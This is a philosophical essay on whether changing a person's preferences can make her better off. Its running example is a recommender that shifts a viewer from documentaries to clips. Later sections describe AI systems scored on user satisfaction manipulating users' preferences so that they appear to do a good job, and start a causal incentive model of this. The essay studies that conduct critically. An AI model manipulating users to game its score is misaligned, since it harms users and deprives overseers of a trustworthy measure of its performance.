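Heathwood's theory gives its most surprising results when a new preference replaces an old one. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. You could never return to your old life, but a pill would gradually make you stop missing it and want everything about the new one. More of your desires would be fulfilled than if you had stayed. Heathwood holds that the new life would be better for him, yet he would refuse the offer and does not think refusing would be irrational. By the same reasoning, the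 viewer gains 10 when she comes to prefer clips, because a satisfied preference worth 4 replaces an unmet one worth minus 6.

He accepts this because the alternative seems worse. If we judged every possible life by the desires a person actually has, someone's usual dull dinner would be better for her than an unfamiliar cuisine she has no wish to try but would love. We would also contradict ourselves about the billionaire's offer, since the old life would be better for a person if she refused and the new life would be better for her if she accepted. Parfit had already made this point with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, either of which he would be glad to have chosen.

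On Heathwood's theory, people gain when they acquire a new preference and it is satisfied. The wish for clips on the bus is worth 4, and another such wish would add 4 more. Heathwood imagines himself in a dentist's waiting room, enjoying the piped-in Muzak, while his twin listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones. If their desires are equally strong, they are equally well off. Good music can make people better off than Muzak only by holding their interest for longer or arousing stronger desires. Heathwood adds in a footnote that someone who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off keeping a taste for Muzak. The recommender's operators could similarly argue that someone who will never get to watch documentaries is probably better off with a taste for clips.

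### Satisfaction as the cancelling of a debt

Fehige's doctrine, which he calls antifrustrationism, drops the assumption that satisfying a preference adds any value. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes, in a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes in its *Antifrustrationism*. On his view, what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. Peter Singer similarly compared morality to a ledger in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993). Creating a preference enters a debit, and satisfying it only cancels that debit. Singer returned to the ledger in a symposium on possible preferences that Fehige and Wessels published in *Preferences* (1998).

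The best argument for the view is that a preference gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it. If Kate wants a red kitchen, we have some reason to paint it red because she wants it, but that gives us no reason to make her want it. *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities*, an essay on the ethics of creating lives, defends the same claim about interests in general. Promises are similar. If I promise to phone a friend on Tuesday, I ought to phone, but people don't make extra promises just to keep more of them.

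Antifrustrationism handles both original cases well. Kate's score is zero both before and after the pill. The addict's fulfilled morning desires also add nothing to his score. That leaves only his frustrated wish not to be an addict, so the drug makes him slightly worse off. The viewer who acquires a wish for clips on the bus gains nothing, and she now has a wish that someone could frustrate by raising the price.

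Antifrustrationists may have to recommend shaping preferences. While the viewer wanted documentaries and couldn't get them, she had a frustrated preference worth minus 6. Once she wants clips instead and gets them, she has no frustrated preference, and her score rises to zero. The improvement comes entirely from losing her unmet taste for documentaries, because satisfying her taste for clips adds nothing. The site wouldn't need to supply clips, since a pill that made her indifferent to all television would do as much good.

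Suppose she also has a preference of strength 3 against anyone altering her tastes. Shaping frustrates this preference, but minus 3 is still better than minus 6, so an antifrustrationist would object only if she minded the change more than she minded missing documentaries. Suppose instead that the site had been giving her all the documentaries she wanted, and that she has no preference about whether her tastes change. On Heathwood's theory, switching from documentaries to clips leaves her 2 worse off, because a weaker satisfied preference replaces a stronger one. On Fehige's antifrustrationism she loses nothing, so in this case Heathwood's theory gives more protection against shaping.

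Music raises another problem for antifrustrationism. A parent who teaches a child to love string quartets, and then plays them to her, seems to have enriched her life. An antifrustrationist has to say that the love of music doesn't in itself improve her life, though it may relieve boredom or loneliness that she already wanted to be rid of. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), Singer recognized a broader version of this problem. He compared a universe without sentient beings to one with billions of people who lead rich and full lives but have some unsatisfied preferences. The debit view ranks the empty universe higher, which he found hard to accept.

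### Getting rid of the desire instead

Isaiah Berlin found the same structure in a common definition of freedom. In the original version of his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He later saw that on this definition a man could become free by giving up the desires he could not fulfil. Berlin compared this to getting rid of a leg wound by cutting off the leg. The definition also implied that a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed, and Berlin mentioned the "hidden persuader", or advertiser, in the same passage.

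Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open to a person, whether or not she wants to go through them. A slave who has trained himself to want nothing beyond his master's house is no freer than before. So the viewer gains no freedom when she stops wanting documentaries, and she loses some if the site then drops them from its catalogue, even though she will never notice. If the site keeps them and she could easily find them, she still has that option, and an objection to shaping her preferences would have to rest on something other than the number of options.

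Berlin's argument about freedom applies to welfare only with a further premise. Freedom can depend on options that a person does not care about, but it is much less clear that her welfare can. Berlin granted that self-denial may bring serenity and strength, and denied only that it enlarges liberty. Someone who has lost the use of her legs may be wise to stop wanting to run marathons, and her friends might well help her to stop. Defenders of the desire theory can therefore accept his argument and still hold that people can benefit from losing desires they cannot satisfy. His argument does count against the view that being satisfied and being free are the same thing.

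Those who think that the viewer's welfare suffers need a theory that still counts her old preference after the recommender has removed it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (St. Jules, 2024) proposes one, starting from a case by the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these attachments with a happy obsession with, say, reading science, and would raise his lifetime well-being. John Rawls objected that theories which favour such exchanges treat us as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. St. Jules thinks that the pill may be worse for Arneson if he prefers not to take it.

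People often misjudge what is good for them, so Arneson might be wrong about the pill. St. Jules replies that people usually make such mistakes by neglecting attitudes they have or will have. A student who skips the dentist ignores how she will feel about toothache next year, and she will feel that way whatever she thinks now. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he never forms the attitudes that would have made him welcome it, so he isn't neglecting anyone's wishes, including his own later ones.

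St. Jules recommends a "preference-affecting" theory, which favours satisfying preferences but is neutral about creating preferences that will be satisfied. In one version, only the preferences that people already have count, and in another, only those that will exist whatever we choose. In the first version, the viewer's taste for documentaries still counts, at minus 6, after she has lost it, and her taste for clips never counts. Changing her tastes therefore gains nothing, and it makes things worse if she was against the change. Most critics of the recommender want this verdict on the swap.

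But on this theory, a parent also gets no credit for the child's new love of quartets, except to the extent that it serves interests the child already had. A compromise would give new preferences some weight, so that changing a person's attachments would be good for her only if the gain were large enough. St. Jules rejects this compromise, arguing that it still imposes other people's attitudes on her. It might still work better for children, who have few settled preferences and would be badly served by a parent who respected only those.

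### What a person wants from her life as a whole

Parfit looks for a way to disregard the addict's morning desires while keeping the desire theory. He rejects the obvious proposal, which is to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have, because it implies that agony cannot be bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony intensely desires not to be in that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, since without it she would not be in pain, so the proposal would have us ignore it.

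Parfit proposes instead to count only global preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict globally prefers not to be addicted, both before and after the injection. In forming that preference he has already taken account of all his future mornings, so counting each morning's desire as well would be a mistake. Parfit also compares fifty years of great happiness and achievement with an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up daily satisfactions, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit would globally prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be better for him.

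Heathwood replies to the second argument by comparing a series of lives. A life twice as long as Parfit's fifty years and about 95 per cent as good at every moment seems better, and one twice as long again and only slightly less good seems better still. Repeating this step eventually leads to the drab life. If each life is better than the one before it, the drab life is the best of them all, contrary to Parfit's first impression. A person who prefers each step but rejects the final result has inconsistent global preferences, and it isn't clear how a theory could use those preferences to determine which life is best for him.

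He also finds the term "global" unclear. An ambition to become a philosopher is about as large as a desire can be, yet it is not about one's whole life. An addict thinking of this morning's injection can also consider that injection as a whole, which would make his desire for it global.

Even if we set these difficulties aside, the theory protects only people who can still object to their new preferences. It gives the right answer about the drug because the addict regrets his addiction. If the drug also made its users glad to be addicted, the addict would have a global preference for addiction if he took it and against addiction if he didn't. In his discussion of *King Lear*, Parfit compares such alternatives by looking at what the person would prefer in each. The better alternative is the one in which he would have the stronger preferences fulfilled. By this test, a viewer who would be mildly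 pleased if she still loved documentaries, and delighted if she came to love clips, is better off with clips. The theory therefore gives someone shaping her preferences a reason to change her view of her life as well as her taste in programmes.

The global preference theory more often fails to settle whether satisfying an added preference counts, because few people have a view about their lives that determines whether they should watch clips on the bus. Kate probably has no global preference that involves the tree either, so the pill and the paint do her no good, as Fehige thought. The theory works best for music. Someone who comes to love string quartets is usually glad to have become a person who loves them, and might have welcomed the prospect beforehand. The theory can count her new love as a real gain while denying that the addict gains anything.

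### Wants that production creates

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the assumption that a rich country must benefit from producing more consumer goods. Other economists defended this production by pointing to the wants it satisfied. Galbraith argued that in rich societies production itself creates many of those wants, partly because people want what their neighbours have and partly because firms advertise. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that satisfying these wants could not justify the production that created them.

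Galbraith illustrated the argument with a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or orange squash. If the demons came from nowhere, we should applaud anyone who supplied the shirts. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. This is close to Singer's ledger, though Galbraith had the practical aim of showing that private consumption was less urgent than economists supposed, so that a country could afford to spend more on schools, parks and other public services.

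In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed with Galbraith that most wants do not originate with the person who has them. Our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and we learn nearly all the others by seeing what people around us enjoy. But Hayek argued that this does not make the learned wants unimportant. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had ever written any, so Galbraith's reasoning would imply that all literature, music and painting have little value.

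Hayek is right that a want is no worse for being learned, but his example of novels proves less than it may seem to. We believe novels are worth having for many reasons, such as the understanding and pleasure they give, and not merely because novelists satisfy a demand they created. Galbraith could accept this and ask whether there are similar reasons to value the latest model of car. If the only reason is that people now want the car, Hayek's example doesn't answer Galbraith's challenge.

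Hayek also argues that producers influence what consumers want but no producer can determine it, because each competes with all the others and with everything else that influences people. This is a reasonable description of shops on a high street in 1961, but it is less reassuring when applied to a recommender that steers the same viewer every evening. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Keyun Ruan (2026) similarly observes that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they have helped to induce, intensify or narrow. Ruan concludes that people's choices are not always independent evidence of how well off they are.

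### Requiring that the preference be the person's own

If nearly all wants come from other people, we can't pick out the acceptable ones by asking whether they have an outside cause. L. W. Sumner proposed a more selective condition in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He was not a desire theorist. He thought a person can get what she wanted and find no satisfaction in it, and he identified welfare with happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life. He added that this happiness must be authentic, which requires that she be adequately informed about her life and judge it autonomously. Desire theorists can borrow the condition by counting the satisfaction of a preference only if the preference is autonomous.

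The strongest support for it comes from people whom hardship has taught to expect little. The economist Amartya Sen described labourers and subordinated wives who take pleasure in small mercies because hoping for more would be unbearable. Their satisfaction may be sincere, but Sumner thought we cannot treat it as their own verdict on their lives if indoctrination or oppressive conditions have fixed the standards they apply. To avoid replacing their judgement with somebody else's, he proposed that we accept what people say about their own lives unless we have reason to suspect that they are misinformed or that their standards are not really theirs.

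Heathwood counts desires as inauthentic when they conflict with many of a person's other desires, which seems inadequate for these cases. A wife who has learned to want only what her husband wants may have very few conflicting desires. The more completely someone has shaped her, the more authentic her desires would be by Heathwood's test. He might answer that she is then as well off as she seems and that the wrong lies in how others treat her, but then he has to explain why we would not want such contentment for our own daughters.

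Sumner's condition gives the expected result for the drug and Kate's pill, at least if both were forced on people without their knowledge or consent. Under the condition, the viewer also doesn't benefit from getting clips if the recommender manipulated her into preferring them. The condition is harder to apply to parents and music teachers. A child does not consent to her first violin lesson and has no standards of her own by which to judge it. If the condition rules out every influence a person did not choose, hardly any preference will pass, and Hayek's reply to Galbraith will apply to Sumner as well. So the condition has to distinguish among influences, and whether the child's later love of music counts depends on how it does so.

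Inauthentic preferences still matter. Parfit's addict is in great pain if his supply runs out, whoever gave him the addiction. A viewer who sincerely prefers clips will be annoyed if the site suddenly replaces them all with documentaries, and reasonably so, since the company would be overriding her tastes for the second time. Plausibly, then, satisfying an implanted preference may do a person no good, while frustrating it may still harm her. On this view, the company would get no credit for its viewers' new satisfaction, but it could not simply take the clips away.

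## Telling a person's own preference from an implanted one

To apply Sumner's condition, we need a way to tell which preferences are a person's own. Philosophers call such preferences authentic or autonomous, and they disagree about whether it matters how a preference began. We can compare their answers by keeping the preference fixed and varying its history. Suppose the viewer used to prefer documentaries and now sincerely prefers clips. This change could have happened in four ways.

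A friend may have argued that most documentaries stretch ten minutes of information over an hour, and the viewer may have checked a few and agreed. Advertising may have led her to associate clips with young, adventurous people. The recommender may have shown her a few more clips each week. Or someone may have put a pill in her tea, so that she woke up with the new preference. Apart from her memories of these events, her state of mind is the same in all four cases.

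### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire's history makes no difference to whether it is the person's own. People have desires about their desires, which he called second-order desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving did not move him. When he gives in, he acts on a desire that is in one sense not his own. If he wholeheartedly favoured the craving, it would be his own, however strong it was. This account is structural, because whether a desire is the person's own depends only on how it fits his other present attitudes. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as writing that, where responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided that the person's attitudes are reasonably well integrated.

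On this account, it makes no difference which of the four histories produced the viewer's preference. The preference is hers if she is glad to be someone who prefers clips, even if it came from the pill, and not hers if she is ashamed of it, even if it came from her friend's argument. Both results are open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics object that people do not fully approve of many of their own authentic traits. A man's stubbornness, for example, is still his own even if he regrets it.

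The pill is a harder case, because anyone who can implant a desire can presumably implant approval of it too. Marilyn Friedman described a wife who was brought up to value obedience to her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. On a structural account, her dislike of dishwashing is the preference that isn't her own, and she would be more autonomous if she suppressed it. Friedman thought she might be more autonomous if she acted on the dislike and tried to revise the wish. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, adds that the wish to be obedient may itself be a reaction to a society that offers independent women very little. We could ask whether she endorses that wish, but her upbringing could have produced that endorsement too, and the same question would arise about every further endorsement.

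Neither Frankfurt's requirement of integration nor Heathwood's appeal to conflicting desires rules out implanted preferences, because a manipulator can implant a whole set of values that fit together. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, notes that a person could develop coherently for her whole life along the lines her brainwashers set. Mele illustrates the problem with Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately hardened himself over the years. Sally wakes with a surprising desire to kill a neighbour, sees that it agrees with everything she now values, and kills him. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, expect many people to hold Chuck responsible for his murder but not Sally for hers, although the two have similar motives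 and powers of reasoning.

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes two replies open to structural theorists. They can deny any difference between such people, as Frankfurt apparently did, or they can look for an ability that the manipulated person lacks, such as the ability to reflect critically on her new values. Weimer doubts that she must lack this ability, because the manipulator can leave her powers of reflection alone and make the new values so central to her outlook that she uses them to judge everything else.

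Sally's case is about blame, and a person might be blameless for acting on a desire that is still her own. But the case shows that endorsement and coherence cannot distinguish a preference produced by a pill from one produced by an argument. Anyone who thinks the two differ needs a historical account, on which a preference is a person's own only if it has an acceptable history.

### Preferences that adapt unnoticed

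The social theorist Jon Elster began with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They arise because the person believes she cannot have something, not because of the merits of what she can have. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their wants to their options. The fox is fooling himself, whereas a sailor who moves inland and deliberately takes up hill-walking is planning her character.

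Colburn argues that Elster never found a satisfactory way to tell a person's own preferences from implanted ones. At one point Elster relies on adaptation being unconscious, but most preferences form unconsciously, including the ordinary wish for food or sleep. Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence, which is influence that would not explain the preference if the person knew about it. For example, the fox in the fable could not keep rejecting the grapes for being sour if he thought he was rejecting them because they were out of reach.

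Colburn borrows two examples from Roger Crisp. In one, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, so that people leave their seats wanting some. In the other, a cosmetic called Pongo Peach sells because its advertising plays on an unconscious desire for adventure. Customers would laugh if the advertisement stated the connection openly. Colburn holds that a preference must be free of covert influence to be autonomous, but he leaves open whether that is enough.

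The friend's argument passes this test easily because the viewer can see the reasons that persuade her. The advertising fails if it works like the Pongo Peach campaign, though an advertisement that just announced a new collection of clips would pass. Gradual exposure fails if the viewer, like the fox, decided that documentaries were dull because the site had so few. If she simply got used to clips, it passes, because she can admit this without embarrassment, just as people admit that they love certain dishes because they grew up with them.

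The pill is a surprisingly hard case. While the viewer doesn't know about it, her explanation of her preference is unrelated to the true one, which Colburn treats as a sign of covert influence. But if the pill is strong enough, she might read the label and still prefer clips. Colburn, following Crisp, says that when people learn that subliminal advertising gave them a desire, the explanation for the desire changes. Either they find other reasons for it, or they disown it and it becomes an unwanted craving. The viewer might do neither, because people often like things for no particular reason and are untroubled by that. Colburn's test therefore works best against influences that are too weak to persist once people discover them.

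### Learning where a desire came from

Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by how the person responds, or would respond, to its history. In his original account, as described in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, which for Christman mainly means free of obvious inconsistency, and must involve no self-deception. Weimer recounts that Christman later revised the test to concern her present response. A desire is then autonomous only if she would not feel alienated from it when reflecting on it now, in the light of an adequate account of its history.

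Christman deliberately avoided listing bad processes, because for any process his opponents named, he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. He would not object to the pill if the viewer had bought it herself because she was tired of falling asleep during long films.

Her friend's argument should pass both versions of the test. Advertising passes only for viewers who don't mind when they learn how it worked on them. The secret pill fails the original version if she would have refused it, but it may pass the revised version because she now judges its effects with the tastes it gave her. Weimer suspects the revised test cannot tell apart two people with the same state of mind but different histories, since their present attitudes determine how each would respond.

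Gradual exposure creates a different difficulty for the original test because the viewer changes during it. In the first week she would have objected to a plan to get her to like clips. By the tenth week she half likes them and sees no harm in two more. She might accept every step, even while paying close attention to it. Christman's conditions do not settle whether her initial objection or her later acceptance counts.

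Someone could also defeat the revised test on purpose by adding an ingredient to the pill that makes people approve of pills. Christman noticed a similar weakness in a theory of Robert Young's, since fierce conditioning could make a person identify with a desire even after she learned its source. To prevent this, Christman required that nothing inhibit her reflection, but the extra ingredient need not inhibit it. The viewer may reflect as carefully as before and conclude that pills are a good way to acquire tastes. If we reply that this approval is a distortion, we have to explain why her approval of rational argument, which her teachers encouraged, is not, so we now need a way to tell whether her approval is her own, as we did for her preference.

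### Bypassing, and owning the mechanism

Mele relies less on the person's opinion of the process and more on whether it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values. On the view that Weimer takes from Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a preference is not authentic if it came about this way and the person is now practically unable to shed it. She is practically unable to shed it if the conditions that would free her from it will not arise on their own and she cannot bring them about. Mele makes exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves, and for people who have other attitudes that would support the new preference and were not implanted in the same way.

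An argument works through the viewer's capacities and so raises no problem. Advertising and gradual exposure may partly bypass them, but she can probably lose the resulting taste by watching other things for a while. The pill bypasses them completely, but Mele's condition still does not disqualify the new preference if a week of good documentaries would restore her old one. This does not commit him to calling the new preference authentic, because he describes only one way a preference can fail to be authentic.

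Mele has a reason not to condemn every case of bypassing. De Marco and Cyr retell his story of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but feels a few resistible urges every day. A manipulator adds about one more a day by flashing hidden messages at him, and Carl gives in to one in twenty of these urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for a snack should depend on whether the urge came from the manipulator. That seems right for a single snack. But a recommender's effects accumulate, and a thousand resistible urges may leave a person with a settled taste. Mele's more recent condition on responsibility concerns sudden and radical changes like Sally's, so it doesn't cover someone who changes just as radically over ten years.

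A desire with a good origin can also stop being autonomous. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges it best to lose the desire, but cannot. Weimer adds Beth, who has the willpower to quit if she judged it best, but whose addiction prevents her from thinking rationally about it. He concludes that a desire is autonomous only if the person can recognise when new evidence calls for giving it up, and can then do so. People with immovable convictions, such as Martin Luther, still meet this condition if they could respond to good evidence that they were wrong. For gradual exposure, however it began, we can ask whether the viewer could notice if clips started to make her miserable, and stop.

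John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the mechanism that leads a person to act, such as ordinary deliberation. As Mele explains, they hold that she makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, and she must base these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. The argument changed the viewer's mind through deliberation, for which she presumably took responsibility while growing up. The same may be largely true of advertising and exposure, since adults know that slogans and habits sway them and still expect to answer for what they do. A pill might introduce a mechanism for which she has not yet taken responsibility, though she might do so after living with it for a year. The account therefore explains when we may hold her responsible for her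 choices better than it explains whose tastes they express.

Mele also doubts that the beliefs need the right history. His character Phil has long thought, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. Overnight, brain surgery gives him the opposite belief without drawing on any of his experience. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers will agree that getting this belief from surgery means he deserves none.

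### First values, and people with no past

Like Sumner's condition, every historical account has to deal with children, whose first values come from other people. Later values grow out of these early ones, so Sally may seem to differ from an ordinary child only in how quickly she acquired her values. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) attributes to incompatibilists the view that we fail to govern ourselves whenever causes beyond our control determine our motives, and that mind control is only a vivid example of this. If they are right about self-government, we still need another term to distinguish a friend who changes our preferences by argument from a stranger who changes them with a pill.

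Mele's idea of bypassing a person's ability to assess values doesn't by itself separate ordinary upbringing from indoctrination. A two-year-old can hardly assess values at all, so there is little for her parents to bypass, but the same reasoning would excuse a cult that raised her from birth. Indoctrination, however, can deprive a child of the ability ever to question what she learned, in which case those who taught her govern her. It therefore seems reasonable to judge early influences by the abilities they leave a child with, and later influences by whether they work through the abilities she already has.

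The opposite problem arises for people with no past. Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can drop. If an authentic preference required a good history, none of hers would qualify, yet they seem to be hers. Donald Davidson would have rejected the example, because on his view a being with such an origin has no thoughts. Mele therefore adds "minutelings", cloned bodies that are kept unconscious for years, receive a copy of a real person's psychology and then live for at most a minute. Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides in that minute.

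Because of such cases, Mele prefers a negative condition, which excludes certain histories, to a positive one, which requires a certain kind of history. Athena satisfies a negative condition because nobody has manipulated her. She is harder to fit into Fischer and Ravizza's account, since she cannot have learned from the consequences of her own past actions that she is responsible for what she does.

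The minuteling also helps to identify part of what went wrong with Sally. The psychologists destroyed values she already held, but the minuteling had no values before his makers gave him all of his. Similarly, the pill replaced the viewer's preference for documentaries, whereas a child's first violin lesson may replace nothing. Changing an existing preference therefore seems to need more justification than creating a new one. But replacement cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that gave babies a lifelong craving for its own brand of sweets would be doing something wrong even though it replaced nothing.

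### Whether it matters who gains

The sweets company profits from the craving it creates, but whether a preference belongs to someone does not seem to depend on whether anyone meant to create it, let alone on whether anyone gained. De Marco and Cyr discuss theories they call manipulator-focused, which hold that being subject to another agent's will reduces a person's freedom and responsibility. The usual objection involves someone like Natalie, who is as kind as Sally and undergoes the same transformation, but through a freak natural force. If Sally's new values are not her own, it is hard to see how Natalie's could be.

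Gain matters in other ways. Sally has someone to blame, whereas Natalie was only unlucky. An agent that stands to gain from a preference also has a reason to produce it, whatever the subject would think of it. Franklin and colleagues mention "sludge", behavioural scientists' term for influence designed to benefit the influencer at the expense of the person influenced. Sludge discourages what is in her interest or encourages self-defeating behaviour, often by making the better choice slow or complicated.

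How suspicious we should be depends on what the agent gains and who can check its work. A violin teacher earns the same fee whether her pupil comes to love Haydn or Bartók, and we can judge her teaching by whether he plays in tune. Parents have more at stake, since a child who wants to take over the family shop may support them in old age. But most parents also care about the rest of her life, and they will have to face her if she comes to resent what they did. A seller of running shoes gains from one particular preference, but his customers know this and can discount what he tells them or go to another shop.

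An agent scored on satisfaction differs from all of these because it gains from any preference that is easy to satisfy, whatever the preference is for. We would normally defend a teacher by pointing to her contented pupils, but we can't defend this agent that way, because its score rewards it for producing contentment. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, conclude that we cannot know whether such a system is doing a good job or has altered its users' preferences so that it appears to be. To judge it, we need a standard like the pupil's intonation, which the agent cannot change by changing the person.

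Whether a preference is authentic does not depend on the motive of whoever caused it. A greedy teacher may awaken a real love of music in a student, and a missionary may brainwash converts out of selfless concern for them.

### Permission to change, and knowing oneself

One possible standard is what people say in advance about how they are willing to change. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes preference-change preferences, a kind of meta-preference that concerns the process of change as well as its result. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes otherwise, so as not to miss out on so much good food. This person would welcome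 a recommender that removed the dislike, while one that catered to it would help keep them stuck with it. They suggest that a recommender able to predict its own effects should ask for permission first, much as film classifications warn people about a film before they watch it.

On this proposal, the verdict on each of the viewer's four histories depends on what she agreed to. She might welcome gradual exposure as a way of broadening her tastes but refuse all advertising, while another viewer might ask for the pill. Colburn thinks that manipulation has to be hidden, but Ashton and Franklin do not, so they can object to an openly labelled pill if someone forces it on the viewer.

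Permission is too strict a requirement for the friend's argument, since few people give permission before a friend persuades them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, an argument can legitimately change a preference by offering reasons that the person is free to reject. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, also distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values, and a change may well be legitimate even if no one asked for it.

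The proposal also has the weakness of Christman's revised test, because a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then truthfully report that they approve. Ashton and Franklin admit this and leave open how easy it would be. They find the relative stability of meta-preferences somewhat reassuring. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. It would help to record what the viewer says before the recommender has influenced her. But people mature, and she could reasonably object if the site still relied at forty on answers she gave at nineteen.

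Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, adds self-understanding to Frankfurt's idea. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. To live authentically, she has to find out which desires she endorses and then act on them. Brown thinks that recommenders frustrate endorsed desires because they learn mainly from behaviour. If someone watches a video for twelve seconds, she may have enjoyed it, hated it, or stopped scrolling because her husband was talking to her. In each case she is likely to be shown more videos like it.

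But recommenders can also help people to understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown sees nothing wrong with this, because House did not defer to the recommendations but answered for herself the question they prompted. People can also draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from what they are shown. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her relatives. She might instead be seeing the posts because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims.

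Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their choices. But if House had specified everything she wanted to see, she might never have come across the series that made her wonder. Explanations would help the viewer. If she knew that the site was showing her clips because it had few documentaries, she would be less likely to conclude that she was a "clips person".

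It is sometimes hard to say whether people are discovering a preference or acquiring one. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly altered the record of views that participants had just given, and the participants often changed their views to match. Someone who learns about herself from a recommender may likewise be adopting a preference it gave her. Neither of Brown's requirements rules out an endorsement that the recommender produced.

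### Questions to ask of a preference's history

None of these accounts gives a satisfactory verdict on every history, but each suggests a question that we can ask about an actual case.

- Does she endorse the preference now? This misses endorsements that came from the same source as the preference, and it wrongly disqualifies traits that she regrets but that are plainly hers.
- Would the influence have worked if she had known about it? This misses any influence that is strong enough to work in the open.
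- Would she have objected beforehand to the whole change, and not just to the next step? This misses the value of things that people learn to appreciate only by trying them, and we cannot ask it about a small child.
- Did the influence work through her ability to weigh reasons? This casts doubt on harmless tastes that come from habit, and it may miss slow pressure in which every step is trivial.
- If she had good reason to give the preference up, could she recognise this and do so? This misses the wrong done to someone whose new taste is easy to lose but who never agreed to acquire it.
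- Would the agent have encouraged the same preference if it had nothing to gain? This misses sincere zealots and natural accidents, and it is unfair to the greedy teacher whose pupils really do come to love music.

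## Writing the two routes into a causal model

These questions all concern one person and one preference, but a company that counts satisfied viewers is dealing with many people. Its recommender will usually find better documentaries for some viewers and shift the preferences of others towards clips. To work out how much of its success came by each route, we have to ask what the viewers would have got if the recommender had used only that route. A causal graph is not enough for this, because an arrow from the recommender's policy to a viewer's preference shows that the policy directly affects the preference, but not by how much or for whom.

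### Adding a decision and a score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplies the missing detail with a structural causal influence model. The model starts from a causal graph with three kinds of variables. The agent sets the decision variables, the utility variables are numbers that add up to the agent's score, and all the others are chance variables. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe the variable it comes from before deciding. Each chance or utility variable has a function that determines its value from the variables that point to it and one random input, which represents whatever the model leaves out. The random inputs are independent of one another. A decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. We can then calculate the average score, and an optimal policy makes this average as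 high as possible.

Three variables are enough for the documentary case. The decision is the recommender's policy, which covers how well it supplies documentaries and whether it pushes clips. The chance variable is whether a viewer prefers documentaries or clips after some months. The utility is 1 if she gets something good of the kind she then prefers on a given evening, and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from the policy to her preference and to the utility, and from her preference to the utility.

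To define the model's functions, we can give every viewer two random numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how easily she gives up documentaries. If the recommender leaves tastes alone, she prefers documentaries when this number is below 0.7. If the recommender pushes clips hard, she prefers them only when it is below 0.2. The second number is her luck that evening, where lower is luckier. A viewer who wants a documentary finds a good one if her luck number is below the site's documentary supply, which starts at 0.5. A viewer who wants clips finds good ones if her luck number is below 0.95.

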